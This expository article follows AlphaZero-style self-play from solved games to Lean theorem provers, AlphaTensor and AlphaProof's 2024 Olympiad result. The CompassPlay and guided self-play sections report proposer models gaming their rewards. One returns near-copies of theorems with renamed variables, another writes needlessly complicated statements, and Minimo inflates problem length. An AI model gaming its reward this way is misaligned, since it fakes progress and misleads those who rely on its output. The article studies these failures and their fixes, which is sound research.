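Researchers can check every move in some simpler games because their solutions are known. In Nim, for example, players take objects from heaps and usually try to take the last one, and a short calculation from the heap sizes gives the winning move. Zhou and Riis (2022) found in *Impartial Games* that AlphaZero-style self-play has great difficulty with Nim. In *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, a Queen Mary University of London article about the version published in the journal Machine Learning, Riis says that such programs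 become competitive while still missing the best move in many positions.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players bite pieces off a rectangular grid and try to avoid the last square. In Connect Four, 79% of the program's moves were the best available, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. In Chomp, it found every winning move on square boards, which have a simple strategy based on symmetry, but chose correctly only 47% of the time on a 10 by 11 board. The search results used as training targets also contained its errors, so self-play could reinforce them.

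In mathematics, this kind of weakness would probably cause a program to miss some proofs, but not to accept faulty ones. A proof checker rejects a faulty argument even if the network rates it highly, but it can't supply a proof that the search never finds.

Kong and colleagues then added the correct moves for some positions to the training, using a program that solves the games exactly. All 60 games on the 10 by 11 Chomp board were now free of mistakes, as were 34 of the 60 on a 9 by 10 board. In Connect Four, every game still contained mistakes.

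## Turning mathematics into a game: theorem provers and AlphaTensor

AlphaZero learned three board games from their rules alone. Lean also has exact rules, so proving a theorem can look like a game in which the theorem is the starting position, tactics are the moves and a complete proof is a win. From 2018 onwards, researchers built theorem provers on this pattern, but they had to find substitutes for several things that a board game provides.

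### What Go provides and proof does not

In self-play the opponent improves along with the program, so the program can learn from most games. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, argued that the key role of self-play is to supply a curriculum, a series of tasks that become harder as the learner improves. A mathematical statement's difficulty does not adjust to the prover in this way. If the statement is far too hard, every attempt fails, and if the prover can already prove it, another proof teaches it little. Somebody therefore has to supply the prover with problems of suitable difficulty.

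Rewards are also scarcer than in Go, where every game has a winner. A proof attempt earns a reward only if the proof passes the checker. A failure carries little information, because the statement may be false or the prover may have stopped one step short.

A Go player never has more than 361 moves to choose from, whereas the number of possible moves in Lean is unlimited because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. For example, the proof that the square of an odd number is odd depends on writing 2k² + 2k after `use`, an expression that a prover can't pick from a fixed list of moves. Most provers for Lean therefore have a language model write candidate tactics, and Lean rejects those that produce errors.

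Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, point out two further differences between Go and theorem proving. A weak move in Go does not necessarily lose the game, but a single tactic can replace a true goal with an unprovable one, on which the search can waste much of its time. A Go program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, but when a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the prover has to prove all of them.

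### A small search in Lean

Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a simple theorem: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. In the current version of Lean, a proof can look like this:

```lean
theorem add_same (m n k : ℕ) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih =>
    apply Nat.succ_le_succ
    exact ih
```

The proof is by induction, which means proving the statement for k = 0 and then showing that if it holds for some k, it also holds for k + 1. A prover that does not know this has to find it by trying tactics:

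| Goal | Candidate tactic | What Lean returns |
|---|---|---|
| Start: n + k ≤ m + k | `exact h` | An error, because h says only that n ≤ m |
| Start | `apply Nat.le_of_eq` | One subgoal: n + k = m + k |
| Start | `induction k` | Two subgoals, A and B |
| A: n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact h` | Nothing left to prove |
| B: n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), given n + k ≤ m + k | `apply Nat.succ_le_succ` | One subgoal, C |
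| C: n + k ≤ m + k, given the same | `exact ih` | Nothing left to prove |

The second tactic is legal because equal numbers satisfy ≤, but its subgoal is false whenever n is smaller than m. Induction is the right choice, and it creates two subgoals. A prover that proves A but not B has not proved the original goal. The search tree therefore branches in two ways. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if every subgoal it creates is proved.

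### Tree search in a simple logic

One of the first convincing attempts avoided the problem of unlimited moves by using first-order logic, a simpler formal language than Lean's. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, started with a compact prover that assumes the theorem is false and tries to derive a contradiction. Each step connects the current goal to one of the available facts, so the program can list every legal step.

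They replaced the prover's search strategy, which tries all short proofs before longer ones, with Monte Carlo tree search. The program ran 2,000 playouts, committed to one step as a Go program commits to a move, and continued from there. A finished proof scored 1. At first, an unfinished proof scored 0.95 to the power of the number of open goals, so four open goals gave 0.81. After each round of attempts, the program learned a policy from how often the search had tried each step, and it learned to estimate value from whether attempts had succeeded. It used decision trees for both because neural networks were slower and not clearly better.

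The problems came from the Mizar library of formal mathematics, and other automatic provers had already solved all of them. On 3,252 problems the program had not trained on, choosing steps at random solved 431, tree search without learning solved 804, and the original prover with its hand-designed strategy solved 1,143. The trained program solved 1,624, or 42.1% more than the original.

That comparison gives each prover 200,000 steps, but the trained program took about four times as long per step. Giving the original prover more time would probably not have closed the gap. On a smaller set of 2,003 problems, it solved 1,034 with four million steps, while the trained program solved 1,235 with 200,000. The trained program had practised on those same problems, so this second comparison is less fair. Still, a version of AlphaZero's method worked on proofs before the 2019 survey of AI researchers,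 at least where a person had supplied many solvable problems.

### Training on one's own proofs

Polu and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, moved to Lean. They used a language model with 774 million weights that had learned from general text, mathematical text and the human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. They then improved it by expert iteration:

1. The model attempts every statement in a collection, using a search that favours goals it expects to finish in few steps.
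2. Lean checks the attempts, and the program keeps the successful proofs.
3. Training starts again from the original model, using the human proofs and all the successful proofs so far.
4. The new model attempts the collection again.

Over eight such rounds, the share of unseen library theorems that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Theorems that already had a human proof in the training data were also useful, because the model found new proofs of them, and the average proof length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0.

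In a separate experiment, Polu and colleagues tested whether a collection of problems could replace an opponent. They generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to different depths to control the difficulty. The retrained models eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth, while the original model, given repeated attempts without retraining, proved none. The easier inequalities had prepared the models for harder ones, much as playing a weaker version of itself prepares a program in self-play.

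The gains were smaller on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated competition-style problems, 244 of which are reserved for the final test. To prepare for it, Polu and colleagues wrote 327 textbook problems in Lean by hand, and the model eventually proved 100 of them. The rounds of retraining raised its test score from 33.6% to 36.6%, with 64 attempts per problem, and took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one high-end GPU. Polu and colleagues thought the model's main weakness was that it could not link more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

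### Searching over subgoals

Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed a tree search around subgoals. Starting from the theorem, the search picks a promising tactic at each goal, much as AlphaZero picks a move. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the search follows all of them at once until it reaches unexplored goals. Proving all of these goals would prove the theorem. A language model then writes tactics for each one, Lean runs the tactics, and the network estimates how likely the prover is to prove each new goal.

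The value of a tactic is the product of the values of its subgoals. If induction leaves two subgoals that the network values at 0.9 and 0.4, it scores 0.36, so a tactic that leaves one subgoal valued at 0.5 looks better. Lample and colleagues treated the subgoals as independent as a simplification.

Some of AlphaZero's training method did not carry over to theorem proving. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random weights because the rules of Go supply a list of legal moves. A language model with random weights would never write a valid tactic, so Lample and colleagues first trained theirs on mathematical papers and human proofs. AlphaZero's network also learns to copy how often the search visited each move. Trained in a similar way, Lample and colleagues' model proved 51.6% of a set of theorems in Metamath, a formal language with very small steps. It proved 68.6% when it learned only from the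 shortest proof found for each theorem. This is probably because most of the goals a proof search visits do not lead to a proof, and a model that copies the search learns from those too.

The value estimate also seems to have mattered less than in AlphaGo, because the Metamath result fell only from 68.6% to 64.8% without it.

In the main Metamath experiment, the system proved 65.4% of a held-out set of theorems before it learned from its own searches, and 82.6% afterwards. The second figure includes every theorem it proved at least once while practising on that set. On theorems it had not practised, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 72.4%. In Lean, the system proved about 41% of the miniF2F test and 139 of the 327 textbook problems, compared with 100 of the textbook problems for Polu and colleagues.

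That benchmark has since become too easy for the strongest provers. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, report a score of 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which uses a large language model to write whole proofs. Their own small tree-search prover reaches 50.8%, more than Lample and colleagues' system, with about a ninetieth of the computing. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, reach 79.9% with a model of 1.7 billion weights, after 60 GPU-days of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 competition problems. Both papers' provers borrow from AlphaProof, DeepMind's Olympiad prover. REAP rates a tactic by its hardest unfinished subgoal and searches that subgoal first. Its proofs took fewer steps as training went on, partly because each step did more.

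### Programs that set their own problems

In all these systems, people chose the problems or wrote the program that generated them. A closer equivalent of self-play has one part of the system propose theorems and another part prove them. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, tried this without human proofs. Their system, Minimo, starts with random weights and the axioms of one area, such as arithmetic or group theory.

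The proposer writes a statement piece by piece, and the program allows only continuations that keep it grammatical. Even an untrained network therefore produces well-formed statements, although most are false or too hard to prove. The prover uses tree search to try to prove each statement. Minimo then rates each proof by how unlikely the current network was to find it, labels the least likely tenth "hard", and trains the proposer to write more statements like those.

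At first the prover succeeds on only 10% to 20% of the statements, which would leave little to learn from. Minimo therefore also learns from failed searches, using anything the prover established along the way. If the proposer suggests 2 + 1 = 0, the search will fail, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. The program stores this as a theorem with a proof and trains both the proposer and the prover on it. Without this technique, called hindsight relabelling, the proposer soon produced only easy statements.

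Over five rounds of 200 statements each, the system's longest proof in group theory grew from four steps to nine. The system also became better at proving theorems it had never seen, though the test had only 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a teaching game about the natural numbers.

Minimo also showed how a proposer can go wrong. Its early statements in group theory included e = e, where e is the identity element, the group's equivalent of 1. In the last round, the statement with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). This is harder to prove but no deeper. Poesia and colleagues blame the lack of a growing library of proved results. Minimo proved everything directly from the axioms, so the easiest way to make a problem harder was to make it longer.

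### From STP to guided self-play

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied the idea to a large language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. The model both proposes statements and tries to prove them. To get better at proposing, it trains on those of its earlier statements that its current version could only just prove. Its proving improves through expert iteration on both the original problems and the new statements. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems in Lean, compared with the previous best of 13.1% from expert iteration alone. It scored 65.0% on the miniF2F test but solved only eight of 644 Putnam problems, with 3,200 attempts at each.

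*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the proposer in STP tended to drift towards a few topics even when its starting theorems were varied. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, ran the training for much longer and found a more serious problem. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write needlessly complicated statements.

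Their remedy was a third role, the guide, which scores each new statement for its relevance and clarity. In each round, the proposer looks at the theorems that the prover has not yet managed and writes a simpler, related statement for each one. The prover makes eight attempts at every problem, old and new. The proposer's reward for a statement is

reward = (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score, from 0 to 1. The first factor drops to zero if every attempt failed or if the statement was among the easiest 30% in the round. A clean, relevant statement that the prover solved twice in eight attempts might have g = 0.9 and earn 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A clumsy one that it solved only once might have g = 0.2 and earn 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175, although it was harder.

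Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposed statements eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other". With the guide, the share stayed near its level in the original problems. The guide is a language model, but people partly shaped its judgments. Bailey and colleagues read the statements from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them.

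Bailey and colleagues trained the system on 3,323 theorems for 200 rounds. From fitted curves, they estimate that with unlimited training it would prove 7% more of them than the best ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains only on the given theorems. By the end of the 200 rounds, the system's seven-billion-weight model had solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had practised on those theorems, so the comparison is weak evidence of which would do better on new ones.

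*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that two equally hard problems may not be equally useful. The system compares how the prover's weights would change after learning from a problem's solution with how they would change after learning from a chosen reference proof. The proposer earns more when the two changes point in the same direction. In the Lean experiments, the reference was the prover's own proof of a theorem that the proposer had just seen. The proposer learned to earn a high reward by returning the same theorem, often with only the names changed. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies.

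Reducing the reward in proportion to the overlap with the original theorem suppressed the copying. The corrected system matched what the difficulty-based method achieved in 150 rounds, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method had only one run, so some of that saving could be luck.

### What theory proves about proposers and provers

These experiments do not show whether the process can continue indefinitely. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, proved in June 2026 that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They picture all theorems as points in a network, with links between similar ones, and make five assumptions:

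- The system starts with a stock of theorems whose proofs it knows.
- After training on a sample of theorems, the prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share, ε, of theorems of the same kind.
- For any prover of the type in use, the chances of success on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The system can list every theorem linked to a given one.
- The network is infinite and well connected. In the simplest case, at least a fraction 1/κ of the links from any finite set of theorems must lead outside it.

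The third assumption does most of the work. If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability p, it succeeds on each neighbour with probability at least p/2, so repeated attempts will find a proof. The system then trains on the new proofs, which raises the chance of success there, and takes another step outwards. As long as ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of provable theorems after t rounds is very likely to be at least a constant times

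((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.95/0.875 and its square is 1.18, so the guaranteed number rises by 18% a round and doubles about every four rounds.

The fifth assumption is demanding. A grid-shaped network doesn't satisfy it, because a large block has few links across its edge compared with the number inside. Chen and Li's example, a ring of problems that each require an exponent one larger than the one before, illustrates the third and fourth assumptions, but it is finite and so cannot satisfy the fifth. Nobody has shown that real mathematics satisfies all five.

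The number of theorems could also grow exponentially without the prover learning anything interesting, since the new theorems could all be longer and longer sums. So Chen and Li propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of something the prover can already prove. Two provers with equally many theorems can differ greatly on this measure if one's theorems are all in a single cluster. Chen and Li also describe a proposer that chooses neighbours so as to spread out. This expresses the guide's preference for varied and relevant problems mathematically, but it cannot identify which theorems a mathematician would care about.

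### AlphaTensor's game for one player

DeepMind avoided most of these difficulties in 2022 by choosing a mathematical problem that already resembled a game. The problem was to multiply two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. The school method needs eight for a pair of 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, though it requires more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice multiplies a pair of 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

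*Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero that searches for such algorithms by playing a single-player game.

The state of the game is a three-dimensional block of numbers that records which products still have to go into which entries of the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices, the block measures 4 × 4 × 4 and starts with eight ones and 56 zeros. A one in a particular position means, for instance, that a₁₂ × b₂₁ must be included in c₁₁. Each move is a single multiplication, for which the player chooses a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the entries of the answer that will use their product. The program then subtracts its effect from the block. When only zeros remain, the list of moves is a correct method for multiplying the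 matrices.

The player loses one point per move, so the shortest method gets the highest score. If it reaches the move limit with numbers still in the block, it loses more points, based on an estimate of how many more moves it would have needed. Even a poor game therefore produces a useful score, which a failed proof attempt usually does not.

Strassen's method shows why the game is hard. One of its moves multiplies (a₁₁ + a₂₂) by (b₁₁ + b₂₂) and uses the product in c₁₁ and c₂₂. If played first, this move clears two of the block's eight ones but puts −1 in six places that held zeros, so the number of non-zero entries rises from eight to twelve. The position looks worse, but six more moves finish the game, for a total of seven, whereas clearing the ones individually takes eight.

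For 4 × 4 matrices, a move consists of 48 numbers, and AlphaTensor chose each from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. That gives 5⁴⁸, or about 10³³, possible moves, compared with about 250 in Go. As in theorem proving, the network picks out a small sample of moves for the tree search to examine. Practice problems were easier to make than in theorem proving, because DeepMind could add up the effects of random moves to get a block with a known solution.

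AlphaTensor found Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices and improved on the best known methods for several larger sizes. The table shows the number of multiplications for some of these sizes. Arithmetic modulo 2 uses only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Best before | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 | 48 (2025) |
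| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 (2022), 93 (2025) |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 93 (2025) |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | |

AlphaTensor's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications was its most celebrated result, because nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in more than 50 years. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2 and similar systems, so it cannot replace Strassen's for ordinary numbers.

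Other researchers soon improved on some of these results without a neural network. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a method for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, using a search that makes small changes to one correct method to get another. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole searched only for methods with a certain symmetry and found one that needs 93 multiplications and also works in ordinary arithmetic.

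The improvement for 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs and keeps the better versions. In May 2025 it found a method that uses 48 multiplications but needs complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. A month later Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication version that does not need complex numbers.

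## AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaTensor's designers could generate practice problems at will, but this is much harder for a theorem prover. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a prover that learned from machine translations of ordinary mathematics problems. Together with a geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the first medal-level result by an AI system. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) described the method in Nature sixteen months later. Its co-authors include David Silver and Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul.

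### Translating a million problems

DeepMind started with about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into Lean. Experts translated some 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. The public version of Gemini then wrote similar reasoning for the rest, which gave about 7,000 examples. Next, the translator produced new versions of problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to the expert's. Each success became another example, bringing the total to about 70,000.

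The finished translator produced about 80 million Lean statements, roughly 80 for each original problem. Shortly before the 2024 contest, Lean experts accepted its first attempt on only 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems. The rate was 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training. Suppose a problem concerns positive whole numbers, but the translation allows n to be 0. The statement (n − 1) + 1 = n is then false in Lean, where 0 − 1 equals 0, so the left side becomes 1. AlphaProof can disprove it by offering n = 0, and Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof. The program has then learned something true about a slightly different problem. Training doesn't require the answer to the original problem, so a bad translation may waste some computing but cannot teach the program a false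 proof.

Accuracy matters much more when the goal is to learn whether the original statement is true. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a later prover on Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean. The prover disproved the collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved, because the Lean statement was missing a condition.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

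AlphaProof has one neural network with three billion weights, which first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. Given a goal, the network writes six candidate tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs.

The estimate counts only the longest branch of the proof. In the earlier proof that n + k ≤ m + k, induction leaves one subgoal that takes one more step and another that takes two. The starting goal is therefore three steps from the end, one for the induction and two for the longer branch, although the whole proof has four tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this measure because it encourages the program to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

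The search uses almost the same formula as AlphaGo's, which adds a bonus for little-explored moves to a score Q. In AlphaProof,

Q = 0.99^(steps remaining − 1)

so a tactic that seems to leave ten steps scores 0.91, and one that seems to leave 30 scores 0.75. When a tactic creates several subgoals, the search favours the one that looks hardest. It can also return to a promising goal and ask the network for six more tactics. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, this first happens after about 2,150 visits.

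Unlike a Go player, who must commit to a move before seeing the reply, AlphaProof has no opponent and can undo any step, so it keeps growing a single search tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget. Lean then rechecks the complete proof from the beginning and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### The training loop

During training, a scheduling program selects statements and chooses at random, with equal odds, whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It gives priority to statements with fewer than eight attempts and to those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Statements that AlphaProof repeatedly fails to solve get a tenth of that priority. Those it has proved 12 times in a row get a thousandth, and those it has disproved are removed. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations, and each recent failure raises the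 number for the next attempt by 17%, up to 16,000. This scheduling keeps AlphaProof working on problems near the limit of its ability, as playing an equally strong opponent does for a Go player.

Every verified proof or disproof becomes training data. The network learns to write the tactic that worked at each goal and to predict how many steps remained. A tenth of the training examples still come from human proofs in Mathlib. Failed attempts do not change the network, whereas AlphaGo learned as much from a lost game as from a won one.

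This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, compared with about 100,000 for the translations. A TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day. By the end of training, the network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

### Extra training on a single hard problem

When a problem is still too hard after the main training, AlphaProof uses a second kind of training, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generates easier problems related to the original and trains on them.

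Gemini receives the Lean statement, along with examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, and writes new variants. These include special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. For example, a variant of a problem about all real numbers might cover only whole numbers. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the conditions or the conclusion. The most promising variants serve as starting points for further ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of statements.

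A copy of the network is then trained in the usual loop on the original problem and its variants. As it proves the easier ones, it learns steps that may help with the harder ones. Polu and colleagues had seen the same effect with their graded inequalities, but they used those for general training rather than to solve one particular problem. Training stops once AlphaProof proves the original problem.

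### What AlphaProof kept from AlphaGo

| Part | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The empty board | Any of about 80 million statements |
| Moves | At most 361 | Unlimited; the network writes six at a time |
| Value estimate | Chance of winning | Steps left in the longest branch |
| Judge | The rules of Go | Lean |
| Opponent | Itself or an earlier version | None |
| Human examples | 160,000 games | 300,000 proof steps, plus general text |
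| Training during the contest | None | Days of training on variants |

AlphaProof keeps AlphaGo's combination of a policy, a value estimate and a tree search, as well as the cycle in which the search produces better examples for the network. AlphaGo's network weighted the legal moves, but AlphaProof can consider only the tactics that its network writes. The search treats these tactics almost equally, because it raises each probability to the power 1/200 before calculating the exploration bonus. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997, and one of 0.001 becomes 0.966. An improbable tactic therefore mainly has to appear among the samples, whereas an improbable move in AlphaGo, such as Move 37, had to overcome a tiny bonus.

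Whether this counts as self-play depends on the definition. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof generates its own experience and learns from it, but it does not play against itself. Its attempts to prove and to disprove a statement have opposite aims, but neither responds to the other, and at most one can succeed. AlphaProof also depends on problems from outside, most of which people originally wrote.

The extra training is closer to self-play because one program sets problems for another. But only the prover learns, since Gemini's weights stay the same however useful its variants are. STP and the guided systems that followed it also reward the problem-setter, so they are closer to two players improving together.

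### The contest

DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five problems outside pure geometry into Lean by hand, much as contestants may receive the problems in their own language. The two judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had agreed to the hand translation because they cared mainly about whether the program could solve the problems. It probably made little difference to the score, because in a separate trial DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

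Those three problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The Lean statement left the answer blank. Gemini generated 500 candidates for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. "All integers" is a tempting wrong answer to Problem 1, but α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The correct answer is the even integers.

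AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. Problem 6 was to find the smallest possible value of a number c. AlphaProof may have refuted so few wrong answers quickly because showing that a candidate is too large requires proving that a smaller value always works, which can be most of the problem.

The results were as follows:

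| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the contest. Gowers and Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42. The gold threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

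Google DeepMind used a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, for Problem 4 because Mathlib lacked some basic concepts of Olympiad geometry, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine that applies explicit rules. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the program added a point E to the diagram to make a certain angle 90 degrees, which created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed. AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

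Contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Judging by the reported times, the combined system would have scored only the seven points for geometry under that limit. Scientific American quoted Gowers as saying that human competitors with as much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He also expected the times to fall and considered the result well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do. The medal comparison therefore overstates the system's speed, but solving Problem 6 at all was remarkable.

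AlphaProof was generally weak at combinatorics, solving only 20% of past Olympiad problems in the subject even with its largest compute budget. People also have trouble putting combinatorics problems into Lean, and DeepMind's experts were still struggling with Problem 5 after a day. On the 2024 problems, DeepMind also tried a language model that reasoned in ordinary prose, and this approach reached gold-medal scores the following year.

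### What mathematicians made of the proofs

Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, announced the result on a discussion site for Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024). Several mathematicians there read the published proofs closely.

Floris van Doorn called AlphaProof's proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The solution to Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument takes place in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Another user, Kevin Lacker, compared this to the pointless moves that AlphaGo made when it was already winning, since a few useless steps don't invalidate a proof.

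Adam Topaz asked whether the program should get a larger reward for shorter proofs. The Nature paper shows that it did have such an incentive, because its value estimate favours fewer steps. But proofs could still contain unnecessary steps, because the step count covers only the longest branch and the extra training stops once the program first proves the target.

Kim Morrison thought the strange style suggested that the program had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. The training data supports this, since nine-tenths of the main training examples were the program's own. Morrison was excited by the result but slightly worried about whether AI and human mathematicians would be able to understand each other.

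Mathematicians disagreed more about AlphaProof's value for research. Kevin Buzzard, who was leading an effort to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, congratulated the team but saw little relevance to research. He argued that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques, while Lean could not yet express even the statements of the interesting theorems in his own field. Morrison thought useful applications were much closer, because a mathematician working on a large problem often wants to know whether some smaller statement is true, and a verified "yes" would help even if nobody could follow the proof. Gowers had told the New York Times that a useful research tool "can't be all that far away".

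### Benchmarks

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three collections of problems in Lean: their corrected version of miniF2F, the school competition benchmark; 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry; and 189 Putnam problems. The table gives the share of each that it solved.

| Method | Average computing per problem | miniF2F test | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
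| Search | 2 minutes on one TPU | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours on one TPU | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier prover in DeepMind's comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 88.9% of miniF2F and 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof's lead on the Putnam problems is more informative than its lead on miniF2F, because the provers used different versions of miniF2F. DeepMind kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data, though the general training text may have contained solutions in ordinary language. The 2024 Olympiad results don't raise this doubt because the problems were new.

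In the table, the extra training did much better than search, but it also used far more computing. Increasing search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 percentage points on the Olympiad problems. If equal multiples of computing had continued to add equal gains, 500 TPU-days of search would have solved about 56%, close to the 58.3% that the extra training achieved. For the Putnam problems, the same calculation gives about 53%, against 56.1%. Search may well have levelled off sooner, in which case the extra training deserves more credit. This can't be settled from the table alone, because the two methods never use the same amount of computing.

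### The stated limits and later systems

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford to train such a system, and that computing for days on one problem is too slow. Competition problems also draw on a fixed stock of concepts, but research often requires new ones. They say that giving a program a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful is an open question.

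Cost and speed have since improved greatly, mostly through a different approach. Moalla and colleagues at Meta built a simple loop around general-purpose language models. The model edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and searches the library freely. If Lean rejects the finished proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. The loop has no search tree or value estimate.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in the full Putnam benchmark, and the last two after further attempts. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in Lean, at about $8 each. Moalla and colleagues can't rule out that the older Putnam problems were in the models' training data, but the 2026 Olympiad took place after the models they used were released.

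They also compared their loop with AlphaProof on 100 research-level problems that mathematicians had already solved. AlphaProof had proved 50. The loop also proved 50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, under a spending limit estimated at less than $0.30 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved 78. The loop also settled eight problems that Formal Conjectures had listed as open, which supports the optimists' view in the 2024 discussion.

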